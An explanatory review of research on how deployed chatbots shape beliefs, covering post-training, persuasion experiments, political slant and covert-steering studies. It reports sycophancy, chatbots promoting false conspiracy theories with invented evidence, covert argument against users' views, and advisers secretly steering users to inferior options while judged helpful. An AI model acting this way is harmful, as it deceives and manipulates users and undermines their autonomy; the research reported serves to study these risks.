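# How deployed AI chatbots influence beliefs and autonomy across whole populations

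## What would it mean for a chatbot to influence a population?

A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a large language model, a computer program that has learned to write by processing an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and its main rivals are Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. People use these products to draft letters and fix code, but also to ask what a symptom means, whether a news story is true and how to vote. They used to take such questions to doctors, newspapers, search engines and friends, and the chatbots' answers can change what they believe.

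A doctor with a mistaken view about a diet may pass it on to a few thousand patients over a career, and another doctor nearby may well disagree. One language model answers hundreds of millions of people, so a mistake in it can reach everyone who asks the relevant question. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, calling ChatGPT in some sense more powerful than any human who has ever lived. Infobae's *ChatGPT ya es más poderoso que cualquier ser humano* (2026) notes that the comparison concerns reach, not intelligence, and that a small improvement to the product helps a vast number of people while a small fault can harm as many. Altman has commercial reasons to describe his product as powerful, but the point about reach holds regardless.

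A chatbot influences a population when people's beliefs differ from those they would otherwise have held. Wide use alone doesn't establish this, since a model could answer a billion questions about pasta without changing anyone's political opinions. To learn what chatbots have done to public opinion, we need to compare the present with a world without chatbots, in which people asked other sources with leanings of their own, such as search engines or relatives. Learning how much power a few developers hold requires a different comparison, with a world in which the same people used the same product but its developer (the company that trains the model and usually runs the chatbot) had set it up to answer differently. In both cases, a chatbot could influence people without changing the average opinion, by drawing their views closer together or pushing them apart.

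### How a developer makes and runs a chatbot

In the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing chosen by the developer. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and many opinions this way, so the choice of text can bias it. If most pages about nuclear power in the collection are hostile to it, the model becomes more likely to produce hostile sentences on the subject, whether or not anyone at the company intended this.

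A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The next stage, post-training, shapes how it answers people. Typically the developer first trains the model to imitate sample answers written by people or other models. Human raters then read pairs of answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a separate preference model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard method, if answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developer then trains the chatbot to write high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

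Post-training therefore passes on the raters' tastes, along with the instructions the company gave them. If raters slightly favour answers that agree with the person asking, the preference model will score agreement highly, and the chatbot will tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users even when this makes its answers less accurate. If raters favour answers that sound balanced, the chatbot may present two sides of a question even when the evidence supports only one. Developers also write rules for contested subjects, and some use another model to judge answers against those rules. A lean that comes from these rules may be deliberate policy.

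A chatbot's answers can also change after it is deployed. The developer places a system prompt before the user's first message, with standing instructions on such things as tone, the current date and subjects to avoid. Users do not normally see it. Changing the system prompt requires no new training, so a developer can alter how the chatbot treats a subject for all its users within hours. Many chatbots also have a memory feature, which stores notes about the user or retrieves old conversations and adds them to the model's input. Many also search the web, and the pages they find can bias the answer.

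A lean from the training text, the raters or the system prompt applies to everyone who uses that version of the chatbot, but memory affects each user separately. If the chatbot has stored a note that a user distrusts vaccines, it may give her a different answer from the one it gives her neighbour. The chatbot then has no single lean that a researcher could find by asking a question once.

### Kinds of influence, and how researchers measure them

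Suppose a town is about to vote on rent control and a resident consults a chatbot. It informs her if it accurately tells her which flats the measure covers. It persuades her if its answer is a successful attempt, fair or unfair, to change her view or vote. It manipulates her if the answer works by bypassing or exploiting her reasoning, for example by inventing a deadline to rush her, though philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. It shapes which issues she thinks about if she asks what the election is about and it mentions rents but not the bus service.

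One answer can do several of these at once. Accurate information also changes minds, often for the better, so a measured change of opinion does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. A chatbot can influence users even when no one is trying to persuade them. Its model can have a latent slant, which is a lean in its ordinary answers that the prompt did not ask for, and users may absorb it.

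To find out whether a conversation changed people's minds, researchers need to know what the same people would have thought without it, which nobody can observe. In experiments, researchers instead randomly assign people either to discuss the topic with the chatbot or to join a control group that does not. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their later answers is an estimate of the effect.

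In a hypothetical experiment, 1,000 people rate their support for a congestion charge from 0 to 100. Half then talk to a chatbot that argues for the charge, and the other half, the control group, talk to it about cooking. Both groups average 50 before the conversations. Afterwards, the first group averages 56 and the control group 52. The control group rose 2 points without hearing the argument, perhaps because of a news story that week, so the estimated effect is 4 points rather than 6. Researchers would report this as 4 percentage points (pp), where one pp is a difference of one on a scale from 0 to 100 or between two percentages. To compare studies that use different scales, they divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely answers vary between people. If the SD here is 25 points, the effect is 4/25, or 0.16 SD.

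Chance can also produce a difference between group averages. With 500 people in each group and an SD of 25, the margin of error is about 3 points, so a measured effect of 4 points could plausibly reflect a true effect as small as 1 point or as large as 7. A study of this size would usually miss a real effect of 1 point. Ten times as many people would bring the margin down to about 1 point. A finding of "no effect" in a small study can therefore mean only that the study could not have detected a small effect, and small effects are the ones in dispute when the audience is very large. An average shift of 4 points also doesn't show how many people changed, since everyone could have shifted by 4 points, or one person in ten could have shifted by 40 while the rest didn't change.

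### Who uses chatbots, and for what

OpenAI said at a press briefing on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The company had already reported 1.2 billion in late September, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Its count for November 2023 was 100 million, according to figures compiled by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). All of these numbers come from OpenAI, and a weekly user may have asked one question or several hundred.

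ChatGPT's rivals are large too. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports a billion monthly users for the Gemini app and more than a billion for Meta AI, but notes that these monthly counts can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's weekly one. When ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said in a company post that people spent four times as much time in it as in the next largest AI app, and also four times as much as in all other AI apps combined. These claims about its lead need care, because both can be true only if nearly all the remaining time goes to a single rival.

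Independent surveys give a better idea of what people do with chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% use them daily. Searching for information was the most common purpose (42% of all adults). Fewer use chatbots for medical advice (20%), news (13%) and emotional support or advice (10%). More adults use ChatGPT (44%) than Gemini (24%) or Copilot (17%), and people under 50 are about twice as likely to use ChatGPT as older adults. Text from language models also reaches people who don't use chatbots, since 60% of adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

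A 2025 study by OpenAI and university researchers, summarised by Infobae, found that about 70% of ChatGPT conversations had nothing to do with work. Use has since shifted further towards looking things up. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer version of ChatGPT, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI*, a November 2026 interview, that people first came for help with writing and coding and now also ask about people, places, money and health. He said that "search-like" queries amount to roughly a fifth of Google's volume, though this estimate depends on what OpenAI counts as search-like. If the trend is real, it matters because a question about health or public affairs gives a chatbot more opportunity to change a belief than a request to tidy up an email.

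News is still a minor use of chatbots. The *Digital News Report* from the Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Oxford, draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The share who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% call AI their main source of news (Reuters Institute, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026). Use is higher among the youngest respondents (17%) than the oldest (5%). It is also higher among the very left-wing (16%) and the very right-wing (15%), partly because they follow the news more closely. A survey that only compared users with non-users would therefore find more extreme views among the users even if chatbots had changed nobody's mind, which is why random assignment matters so much.

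Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is, according to Reuters Institute data. By answering that last kind of request, a chatbot can affect how much people trust other news sources. Users are also more likely than non-users to trust the news that chatbots provide (44% against 17%). Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 4% of respondents say they always or often click through to the original source. That is somewhat under half of the users, and people may overstate such habits in surveys.

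Chatbots have a large audience, but far fewer people use them for a specific topic such as elections. In mid-October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,273 US adults whether they were using chatbots to find information about those elections, and 8% were. Of that group, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, 71% wanted to check things they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote. This means about 3% of all adults sought voting suggestions from chatbots. The 8% figure probably understates how many people encounter political content through chatbots, since someone who asks why rents are rising may not think of the answer as election information.

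### What the size of the influence depends on

Five factors determine how far a chatbot moves a population. Reach is the number of people who use it. Exposure is how often those people receive answers relevant to a given topic, and it can differ greatly from reach. For example, 49% of US adults use chatbots, but 8% consulted them about an election. The effect per exposure is the shift that one conversation causes, measured in percentage points or standard deviations, and random assignment isolates it most reliably. Persistence is how much of that shift remains after a week or a year, though repeated conversations may renew a shift that would otherwise fade. Direction is whether different people shift the same way.

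Reach, exposure, effect and persistence roughly multiply, so if any one of them is near zero, the total influence is small even when the others are large. Whether individual shifts add up or cancel depends on their direction. If a chatbot moves a left-wing user two points to the left and her right-wing neighbour two points to the right, their average opinion stays the same, but they end up four points further apart.

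## How far can a chatbot change someone's mind when it tries to?

Researchers know more about the effect of a single exposure than about the other four factors that determine a chatbot's influence on a population. They usually measure this effect in randomised experiments, where they tell a chatbot to argue for a position. These experiments show how persuasive chatbots can be, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary use, where nobody has told the chatbot to change the user's mind.

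*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest sets of experiments on this question, in which 19 language models argued with nearly 77,000 UK adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the chatbot moved opinion 9.4 percentage points towards its assigned position, relative to the control group. Talking with the chatbot was more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% for its GPT-4.5.

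### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways of making a model more persuasive and found that post-training produced the largest gains, increasing the effect by as much as 51%. Their most successful method resembles the preference model described earlier, except that the scoring model predicts how far a reply will shift the user's opinion rather than how much a rater will like it. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This method raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 percentage points (pp) to about 9 pp, making it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. A group with modest means could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without help from a leading developer. The method added much less to commercial models (0.6 pp on average), perhaps because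 their draft replies were too alike for the choice to matter.

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its post-training did. The researchers estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computation would be 1.6 percentage points more persuasive, whereas two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, which OpenAI had post-trained differently, were 3.5 points apart. Personalisation mattered least, despite widespread fears of arguments tailored to each voter. Giving the model information about the participant added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1 point.

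The wording of the prompt also made a difference. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 pp, 27% more than the 8.3 pp for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques well regarded by campaigners, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the instruction to be persuasive. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 pp of persuasion.

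The extra claims were often wrong. The researchers rated accuracy with a web-searching model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Across all claims, 81% were rated accurate, but for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o the share was 78% under other prompts and only 62% when it was prompted for facts. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model told to produce many facts runs short of accurate ones.

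### Candidates that voters already know

Opinions about candidates can be harder to move than opinions about policies. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025, *Nature*) reports tests of chatbots in three national elections. In the United States, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points.

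The most likely reason for the gap is that Americans had heard about both candidates, especially Trump, for years, so a chatbot could tell them little that was new. Their views were also tied to party loyalty in an unusually polarised contest. This is a conjecture, because researchers can't randomly assign people to countries and the three elections differed in many other ways. If it is right, we should expect chatbots to have more influence in local races, primaries and referendums on unfamiliar questions than in a presidential election.

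### Chatbots against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired participants with either a chatbot or a human, without telling them which. The chatbots moved opinion 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.6 points further than the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters. The debaters had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had also chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and were competing for a top prize of £1,000.

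The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters in two four-hour sessions, using a tool that showed what the chatbot would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters then made 54% more checkable claims, but the chatbots still led by 4.1 percentage points.

The chatbots lost their lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held them to roughly human length and speed. Without that limit, the chatbots wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took about 95 seconds. With it, the chatbots did exactly as well as the debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. They also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37, and participants reported learning less. Chatbots face no such limit outside the experiment, but human campaigners might narrow the gap by pasting in prepared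 text, which the experiment did not allow.

The result suggests that the volume of information drives the advantage, but it could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular reader. People might also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, which would be a poorer reason to change their minds. Participants were bad at judging the accuracy of what they were told, since their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

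### Is it really the information?

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) give some reason for doubt in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested seven models with about 19,000 participants on two issues, the US federal minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. In their second experiment, the prompt asking for facts increased the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points (pp) and that of xAI's Grok 4 from 10.4 to 13.7 pp, but it nearly halved the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5, from 20.4 to 11.0 pp. These figures are not comparable with those above because they count the people who came to hold the chatbot's position, and someone who moves from neutral to mild agreement counts in full.

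Averaged over both prompts, Claude had the largest effect (18.7 pp), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Google's Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok (11.8). The differences between adjacent models are too small to rank them with confidence, although Claude also came first in an earlier round with older models. That earlier round also tested a 30- to 60-second campaign video on the tuition question. The video raised support by 13.5 pp, compared with 20.3 pp for the chatbots. A chatbot conversation takes much longer than an advert, so this shows that chatbots have a larger effect per contact, but not that they have a larger effect per minute.

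Chen and colleagues also rated each conversation for ten persuasive strategies. Urging the user to act, for instance by calling a state representative, had the strongest relation to how far people's opinions moved, while citing sources and numbers had none. This does not show that calls to action persuade people. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) explains why random assignment does not settle such questions. A randomised experiment can estimate the average difference between two conditions, Y(z) − Y(z′), where Y(z) is the opinion a person would end up with after assignment to condition z. But the condition is only an instruction to the chatbot, and the conversation that follows also depends on the participant.

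Fresh and Shin imagine a researcher assigning a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange and the troll inflames it, and the traits that lead them to do so may also affect the opinions the researcher wants to explain. To isolate the effect of one message, we would have to compare the outcomes of two possible next messages after the same conversation. Few experiments do this. A chatbot that makes a call to action, such as suggesting the user phone a representative, may well do so because the user already sounds convinced.

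The limit on length and speed is better evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. But it changed the number of words, the pace and the number of claims together, so we cannot separate their effects. Information is the best-supported explanation for the chatbots' lead over people, but more facts may not make every model more persuasive. This uncertainty about mechanism does not weaken the main results, which measure the effect of running one set-up of a chatbot instead of another. We need this comparison to judge a developer's power.

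### How long the shift lasts

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. In the expert-persuader experiments, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again five to ten months after the conversations. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3 pp), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to tell apart from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues had not registered this longer follow-up in advance, so its results deserve a little more caution than their main results.

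The two follow-ups suggest that the effect fades more slowly over time. If it shrank by 60% every month, only about 1% would be left after five months, but about 14% remained. This comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues. These follow-ups don't show whether a second or tenth conversation would restore the effect, which matters for products that people use every day.

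### From opinions to actions

A shift of a few points on an opinion scale might never lead anyone to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and electoral reform, with their own names and email addresses. People who had talked with a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

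The set-ups that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. More tellingly, the prompt that asked for facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but produced the smallest rise in signatures (16.2 percentage points). Letting the chatbot mix all the strategies produced the largest (23.7 points).

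One reason may be that the two effects occur in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. So a chatbot could affect politics by getting sympathisers to act, without changing anyone's mind, and an opinion survey would not detect this effect.

The last of the expert-persuader experiments measured donations to the charity Save the Children. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity, and could then give it any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the chatbot raised giving by 21 pence per person and the professionals by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1, and neither group's earlier conversation had a detectable effect on how much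 they gave. Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are small acts, so we can't safely infer similar effects on a vote or a large donation.

### Persuading people of things that are false

Chatbots' power to persuade is more worrying because they can also persuade people of false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version, which was allowed to lie, had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. The experiment had no control group, but in earlier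 experiments people who discussed something unrelated barely changed their beliefs.

Arguing for the truth more often produced large changes in belief, a difference the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

In a third experiment, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The chatbot remained about as good at lowering belief (11.0 points), but its ability to raise belief fell by almost two-thirds. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and it often argued against the theory instead. When it did comply, it still had 64% of its former effect. It could use true statements to support a false conclusion by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context,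 which checking a chatbot's claims one by one will not catch.

The last experiment compared four newer models that had their normal safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. The table gives the results for every chatbot that Costello and colleagues told to promote a theory.

| Chatbot told to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
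| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so a developer can evidently build a chatbot that resists this use. The other three models complied in the great majority of conversations. Claude was at least as persuasive as Gemini, although the share of its claims that were false was less than half of Gemini's. This again suggests that outright falsehood is not the main source of persuasive power. Accuracy may still matter more here than it did for political issues, because there is true evidence on both sides of most policy questions but less of it for a false conspiracy theory.

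Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, participants had a second conversation in which they were told that the chatbot had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. But conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came immediately and addressed the exact claims participants had just read. People misled by a chatbot at home are unlikely to get a similar correction.

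People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. Costello and colleagues had participants draft a social media post before and after the conversation and state how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by less than 9 points, even with the most effective models, and the rise could be due to chance. If people behave online as they say they would, false beliefs acquired from a chatbot may therefore spread less from person to person than the changes in private belief suggest.

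### Paid participants and one-sided conversations

All these experiments recruited people who had agreed to take part in a study, usually for pay. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, and they stayed for seven on average, so many evidently found the conversation interesting. But the chatbot didn't have to get them to start talking. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters, who can ignore the messages.

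Participants also heard only one side. In an election both sides can use chatbots, and a voter who talked to two equally persuasive ones might end up roughly where she began. Most of the effects above were also measured against hearing no argument at all, so they include whatever a good leaflet or a well-informed friend would have achieved. Compared with debaters, canvassers and campaign videos, the chatbot had a smaller but still substantial advantage.

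Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because shifts remained months later and participants signed real petitions.

The experiments therefore credibly estimate how much one attentive conversation can change someone's mind, but they probably overestimate the effect of attempts at persuasion amid everything else people read and hear. In an eight-week field experiment, covert persuasion during everyday chatbot use had almost no effect.

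## Do ordinary chatbots shift opinions when nobody asks them to persuade?

People mostly use chatbots to look things up, draft messages or get advice, and few would sit through a nine-minute argument about a policy they hadn't asked about. In October 2026, Yale University researchers had about 2,500 people in 35 US states use ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini to learn about the coming Senate elections. Most wanted basic information such as the candidates' names, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, though 36% asked for help choosing whom to vote for. All the participants already used chatbots every week, so that figure doesn't apply to voters in general.

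This kind of influence is harder to study than deliberate persuasion. A researcher who tells a chatbot to argue for a policy knows the topic, the direction of the argument and that every participant saw it. In ordinary use, the topic may never come up, and when it does, the chatbot's answer may favor one side only slightly. The estimated effect also depends on whether the researcher compares the chatbot with Wikipedia, a search engine or no information at all.

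### How far ordinary answers lean

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested for latent slant in two ways and got noticeably different results. They first told 43 models to pretend to be voters and pick answers to policy questions from a large survey of US voters. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. But few users give chatbots instructions like these.

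They then took the opening questions from 1,019 political conversations between real users and ChatGPT, gave them to five newer models, and had three other models judge whether each answer was conservative, neutral or liberal. The table gives the majority verdicts for the 883 conversations that all three judges rated.

| Model that answered | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (the original answers) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
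| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |

Most answers from every model were neutral, and liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones. However, averages can hide opposing slants. Grok leaned conservative on war and surveillance but liberal on criminal justice, so it looks more balanced overall than it is on any of those subjects.

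These verdicts are rough. All three judges agreed on only 52% to 64% of answers, and they came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, whose models had also written some of the answers. If the judges lean liberal, they may have rated some liberal answers as neutral, and the slant would then be larger than the table shows.

The source of the slant affects how easily a developer could remove it. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the voter survey to three families of models before and after post-training. The models mostly scored near the political centre beforehand, but afterwards all three had moved left by 1.0 to 3.4 points and scored close to strong Democrats, who averaged about −3. This suggests that much of the slant comes from raters' choices, sample answers or company rules rather than from the web pages the models first learned from.

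Post-training may have made the models more consistent as well as more liberal. Before post-training, they gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, which averages out to the centre whether or not a model has a settled lean. Either way, the slant users see depends heavily on a stage of training that the developer controls closely.

### From a slanted answer to a changed opinion

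In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people read summaries of two twentieth-century events, one of them the five-day Seattle General Strike of February 1919. The summaries were either written by GPT-4o or taken from Wikipedia. Digital Watch's *How AI training data is influencing what users believe* reports that GPT-4o's default summaries, written without any instruction to take a side, left readers with more liberal opinions than the Wikipedia entries did.

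In AlphaGalileo's research news release *AI's hidden bias*, Karell, the study's senior author, called the effects modest but said they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. He also stressed that the effects occurred even when the information was accurate. For example, an account of a strike can have every date and number right but give three paragraphs to the workers' grievances and one sentence to the hospitals that ran short of supplies. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a technology policy centre at Princeton University, reports an audit of election answers from 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts. There too, differences in slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, not from their sources or tone.

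The Yale experiment, which compares GPT-4o with Wikipedia, shows that opinions can change when people switch from one respectable source to another, as many people are now doing. Because it compares the two sources with each other, it can't show which is closer to neutral. The strike is also obscure, so most readers presumably had no opinion of it already. The effects might be smaller on subjects they had argued about for years.

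Aldahoul and colleagues studied conversations about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. They recruited 1,523 US participants and, separately for each topic, randomly assigned them to talk with a chatbot for three minutes or to have no conversation. The researchers told some chatbots to argue for one side, some to present both sides, and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. For the chatbots told to argue for one side or to behave naturally, they picked the models whose survey answers on that topic were the most liberal or the most conservative.

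The chatbots instructed to argue moved people's opinions 10.6 percentage points further than the ones that behaved naturally, which had no detectable effect (−0.2 points). The margin of error on that last estimate is roughly 1.5 points either way, so the experiment rules out a large effect but could have missed a shift of one point.

This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the Yale result, because the participants may have seen very little slant. Conversations with the natural chatbots ended on the side that the model's survey answers had predicted only 50% of the time, compared with 60% for the chatbots told to argue. Models that took strong positions when made to choose apparently didn't press them in conversation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short, ordinary chat about a familiar issue does little to people's opinions, but much weaker evidence that a slanted answer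 would do nothing.

AI writing tools can also shift their users' opinions. In two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, a team from Cornell University and elsewhere gave more than 2,500 people a biased autocomplete tool, which suggests how to continue a sentence. Participants' opinions moved towards the tool's position, and warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not help. One possible reason is that people who accept a suggested phrase may come to regard its argument as their own. The researchers chose the bias, so the experiments measure how a biased writing tool could affect opinions, not how biased today's tools are.

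### Detail and tone

A chatbot's wording also affects how much its answers change people's beliefs, even if nobody designed the wording to persuade. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people in the United States judge factual claims and statements of opinion on a slider from 0% to 100%, before and after reading an AI response. The researchers varied how many facts, figures and sources each response contained and how confident it sounded.

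Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also moved people along the slider, but fewer participants switched sides. When a response sounded unsure, participants were more likely to move away from its position, often because they had misread which side it was on.

Most people would want a good reference source to give specific facts in a measured tone, so a developer who improves a chatbot's answers this way may also make any slant in them more effective. In the experiment, participants read single responses and had to reconsider their belief straight after each one. Someone skimming an answer for a date would probably pay less attention to the rest of it.

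### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports the longest test in everyday use, a field experiment with 3,160 participants and a preregistered analysis plan. The experiment randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

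Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, more than ten times as far. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation's effect was about as large as those Chen, Kalla and Le measured in their survey experiments, so the participants were evidently not unusually hard to persuade.

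The smaller effect could be due to chance. If the three groups were the same size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 SD, though adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow it. Even at the top of that margin, the effect would be about 0.12 SD, a third of the effect of one open conversation.

The result's implications for other chatbots and topics depend on how often the policy came up. If a covert argument worked as well as the open conversation, an average effect of 0.034 SD would mean that fewer than one participant in ten had ever encountered one. If instead every participant encountered a covert argument ten times, each occasion would have added about 0.003 SD, roughly a hundredth of the effect of the open conversation.

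The average alone cannot distinguish these two cases. In the first, the chatbot is persuasive but politics rarely comes up, so its influence would grow if people discussed politics with it more often or if it raised the subject itself. In the second, people barely respond to political asides while doing something else, so more exposure would change little.

Fading probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it. Participants may have seen some of the covert arguments weeks before the experiment ended, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, about two-fifths of the effect remained after a month. Fading might therefore have halved the effect of the covert arguments, but it is unlikely to have removed nine-tenths of it.

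Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is convincing for a contested policy and a chatbot that waits for the subject to come up. If a chatbot built to argue against people's views barely changed them in eight weeks, an unintended slant on the same policy should normally change them even less.

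However, the experiment doesn't show how the unmodified chatbot affected its users, because any slant it had would have affected the control group too and canceled out in the comparison. Kalla's result is therefore about the power a developer gains by quietly changing how a chatbot treats one policy, not about how public opinion would differ if people had no chatbots.

### When the user asks for a recommendation

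Covert steering can work much better when people want to be told what to choose. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. The researchers gave 233 participants ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. For each decision, participants rated one good option and three inferior ones, consulted an AI adviser and then rated the options again.

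Some of the advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. They increased participants' preference for that option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 points in emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants described these advisers as helpful, depending on the type of adviser and decision. For the neutral adviser, the figures were 98% for financial decisions and 87% for emotional ones. The difference was too small for a user to tell from her own satisfaction that an adviser was promoting an inferior option.

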